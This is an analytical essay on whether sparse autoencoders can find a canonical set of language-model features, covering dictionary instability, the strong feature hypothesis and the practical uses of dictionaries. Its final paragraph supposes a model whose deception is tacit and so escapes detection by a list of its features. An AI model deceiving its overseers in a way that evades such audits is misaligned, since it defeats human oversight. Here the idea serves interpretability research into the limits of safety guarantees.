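A failed search is stronger evidence that no canonical set exists if the search would probably have found one that did. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a canonical set exists. If sparse autoencoders would find an existing set 90% of the time, their failure lowers that probability to 9%, but if they would find it only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to 47%.

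### Are sparse autoencoders good enough?

Researchers can test this directly on artificial data but not on a language model because, as Makelov and colleagues note, a language model's true features are unknown.

Song and colleagues generated activations from 16 random directions in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. They scored each autoencoder by matching its learned directions one to one with the true ones and averaging the absolute cosine similarities. A TopK autoencoder with the correct width and number of active latents scored 0.97, while a ReLU autoencoder scored 0.63. Two random sets of 16 directions would score roughly 0.6 in so few dimensions, so the ReLU autoencoder had recovered very little of the true set.

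The result changed when the dictionary was too wide. With 80 true features and 160 latents, TopK dictionaries scored 0.95 against the true features but only 0.77 against one another. Song and colleagues explain that several latents can match one true feature about equally well, and different runs select different ones. The score against the true features also covers only a dictionary's best 80 latents, while the score between runs covers all 160. If the best 80 agree between runs at about 0.9, the other 80 agree at only about 0.64.

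In this experiment, a true set exists by construction and each run recovers most of it, yet the runs disagree. So disagreement between dictionaries doesn't by itself show that no true set exists.

The theory doesn't establish that sparse autoencoders are good enough for language models either. Song and colleagues apply a uniqueness theorem to TopK autoencoders, with conditions much like those of Hillar and Sommer. With m latents, of which k are active, the theorem uses a collection of examples of size

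k × C(m, k)²

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from m. For the 16 directions above, this is 940,800. The autoencoder succeeded with 50,000 examples, so training can work with far fewer than the theorem uses. But for 16,384 latents with 32 active, the formula gives a number with 201 digits, so no real dataset could satisfy it.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between autoencoders trained with different seeds to the loss's many local minima, where training can stop. Better training could fix that, but the sparsity penalty would still favor absorption and compound features. Even an autoencoder with the lowest possible loss might therefore return the wrong list of features.

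Good scores can make a dictionary seem more complete than it is. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* points out that a dictionary might capture only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, and still raise the prediction loss by only a small fraction of a unit. Small increases also matter more when the loss is already low. Sharkey and colleagues cite a dictionary with 16 million latents for GPT-4, where replacing the activations with the dictionary's reconstructions raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

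Sparse autoencoders are therefore probably not good enough for their failure to count heavily against the existence of a canonical set. Other methods have failed too. Starting again from 50%, five independent failures, each by a method with a 10% chance of finding a canonical set if one exists, would lower the probability that one exists to 37%. In practice the failures are not independent, because most of these methods look for a sparse sum of directions and would all fail if that form is wrong.

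Song and colleagues regard inconsistency between runs as a fault that better designs can largely remove. On Pythia 160M, their TopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents had an average similarity of about 0.80 between runs, without any mechanism to force agreement. This is a best case, because they chose each design's settings to maximize this score. The average could also include many mismatches. For example, it would be 0.80 if three quarters of the latents matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.2. Still, these results suggest that much of the disagreement is avoidable.

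### Would a better method find the set?

The claim that a good enough method would find a canonical set if there is one is true by definition if "good enough" means able to find that set. But it may be false if "good enough" means describing the activations as well as possible. For example, we can't use reconstruction alone to choose between dictionaries with different degrees of absorption, even if later layers use the parent and child features separately.

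Sharkey and colleagues make a related objection, that sparse dictionaries describe the inputs and outputs of a network's mechanisms but not the mechanisms themselves. A canonical set might consist of computations in the weights, in which case a search through activations would be a search for the wrong thing. They add that attempts to base interpretability on formal theories of causation haven't yet produced canonical units either.

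A method could also find the right units without anyone recognizing them. In *The "Strong" Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives the example of a variable that counts how many times a program has repeated a step. The variable has a simple role in the program but needn't correspond to anything in its input or output. If a language model had such a variable, the texts on which the matching latent fires might seem unrelated. Researchers who judge dictionaries by how easily they can label the latents could then reject the correct dictionary.

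### The strong feature hypothesis

Dictionaries can support the case for a canonical set without agreeing perfectly. Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries for two separately trained one-layer models. The typical latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest counterpart in the other model, compared with 0.46 for neurons. We would expect this if both models had learned many of the same features. Bricken and colleagues also conjectured that the clusters arise because features with similar effects on the output have similar directions. But they acknowledged that there might be no unique way to describe a curve with a finite list of directions, and no correct number of features.

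Smith distinguishes the weak claim that models represent some features as directions, which he considers well supported, from the strong claim that they represent everything this way. He calls the strong claim, combined with the idea that each direction has a single meaning people can understand, the strong feature hypothesis. If it is true, a long enough list of features would completely describe the model. He argues that successful examples, however many, support only the weak claim.

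He asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of breeds, and whether "greyhound" is simpler. Everyday concepts have no obvious smallest unit, so it would be surprising if a model's features always matched them. However, this is mainly an objection to matching features with words. There may still be a definite answer to whether a particular model stores "greyhound" as a separate direction or as "dog" plus a refinement.

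Smith's argument from tacit knowledge is more damaging. He takes the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can behave as if it knew a rule without storing the rule anywhere. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because it searched many continuations and found that the move led to better results on average. The program stores its choice but may not store the reason for it. Smith doubts that a language model literally contains a search of this kind, and uses the example only to show that tacit knowledge is possible.

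Tacit knowledge would limit what a list of features can explain, but it doesn't show that there is no canonical set. A model could have exactly one correct list of explicitly represented features and still do things that the list doesn't explain.

In the comments on the post, one reader observed that current methods can't distinguish a false strong hypothesis from a true one whose features people can't understand. Another asked whether any experiment could. Smith answered that a structure that has a clear function but doesn't fit the model of independent directions would be strong evidence against the hypothesis, and he cited the circular features that Engels and colleagues found. He added that if true features exist, a wide enough or well-tuned autoencoder should converge on them, and that he knew of no evidence for this even in toy models. Song and colleagues have since provided some with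 a TopK autoencoder that converged when its width and sparsity were right. But they built their data to have a true dictionary, so their result shows only that an autoencoder can find such a dictionary when one exists, not that language models have one.

In a later review of his own post, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong". His main reason was a regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. This is a good objection to treating a label as an explanation, but a weaker one to a canonical set, since a list of units can be correct without explaining how each one gets its meaning.

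### Weaker kinds of canonical set

Failure to find one flat list of features doesn't rule out every kind of fixed structure. Paulo and Belrose suggest thinking of feature discovery as dividing activation space into categories that can be divided again. Other researchers expect the structure to consist of curves or subspaces. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary's width to suit the task. These views suggest three weaker senses in which a set of features could be canonical, each with different predictions.

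A canonical set could be unique up to refinement, meaning that there is one tree of features and dictionaries of different widths show it at different depths. Suppose one run splits a latent for mathematical text into algebra and geometry, while another splits it into textbooks and forum posts. Neither split refines the other, so the two dictionaries can't come from the same tree. If such conflicts persisted in well-trained dictionaries, they would refute the idea of a single tree. Bricken and colleagues already found that latents both split and merge as dictionaries grow, which doesn't fit a strict tree.

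A looser version allows a feature to have several parents, so that "algebra textbook" belongs under both "algebra" and "textbook". This is hard to refute, because the overlaps between any two sets of categories form a finer set. To be testable, this version must also predict that wider dictionaries in both runs have latents for these overlaps and that the model treats the overlaps differently. If either prediction failed, that would count against it.

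A canonical set could instead consist of fixed subspaces, with the choice of basis within each left arbitrary. Different runs could then describe the same plane with different pairs of directions. To refute this, researchers would match small groups of latents across runs and show that the groups span different subspaces. Large groups are a poor test because large subspaces overlap anyway. The idea would also fail if later layers treated particular directions within a subspace specially, because the correct description would then have to specify those directions and not just the subspace.

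The third possibility is that the set is unique relative to a task and a tolerance. Researchers would fix the prompts, the behaviour they want to explain and the error they accept, then look for the smallest set of units that meets these conditions. The set would not be unique if two equally small sets met the conditions but predicted different results for a new intervention on the same task. Song and colleagues cite studies in which incompatible explanations fit the same behaviour, so the set is probably not unique for at least some tasks. A stricter tolerance might eliminate one of the explanations, but if every small change in tolerance produced different units, researchers would learn little about the model.

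The advice to choose a width by task doesn't depend on any of these ideas, because it requires only that some dictionary works well enough for the task, and several different ones may.

### When is usefulness enough?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", and Smith has come to see autoencoders mainly as tools for approximation and exploration. How well this pragmatic view works depends on what the dictionary is used for.

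An unstable dictionary does little harm to detection if researchers test the chosen latent on labelled examples and then keep that dictionary. Sharkey and colleagues mention a latent that was more accurate than the official labels of a dataset about whether sentences are grammatical. Its accuracy doesn't depend on whether another training run would have found the same latent. Instability becomes a problem when someone trains a new dictionary, because the labels given to the old latents may no longer apply and researchers have to repeat the tests. A more common problem is that no small set of latents tracks the desired concept.

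Steering doesn't require stable features, although Song and colleagues count it among the uses that assume them. Researchers can test an edit directly, including its side effects, and its success doesn't depend on finding the same direction in another run. Instability matters only if they also claim that the direction is one of the model's own units.

Explanations of how a model reaches an answer need more stability. If a second group repeats the analysis with the same published dictionary, it will also repeat any mistake that comes from the dictionary. An independent check requires another dictionary and a way to translate between the two. Song and colleagues accept that a single run is useful for exploration, but argue that claims about causes or safety need consistency that has been measured and is sufficient.

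The lack of a stable set of features most weakens claims that nothing was missed. Smith distinguishes finding examples of worrying behaviour from guaranteeing that there are none. One good latent may be enough to find an example, but a guarantee has to cover features that the dictionary may lack.

Training several dictionaries fills only some of the gaps. If a relevant latent has a 75% chance of appearing in any one run, which is about the average for Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, five independent runs will all miss it about once in 1,000 cases. If the chance is only 5%, all five will miss it 77% of the time. More runs also don't correct a bias they all share, such as absorption.

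Even a canonical set might not provide such a guarantee. Smith points out that a bacterium acts as if it were trying to reproduce, although it probably doesn't represent that goal anywhere. If a model's deception were tacit in the same way, a complete list of its explicit features could contain nothing researchers would recognize as a plan to deceive.
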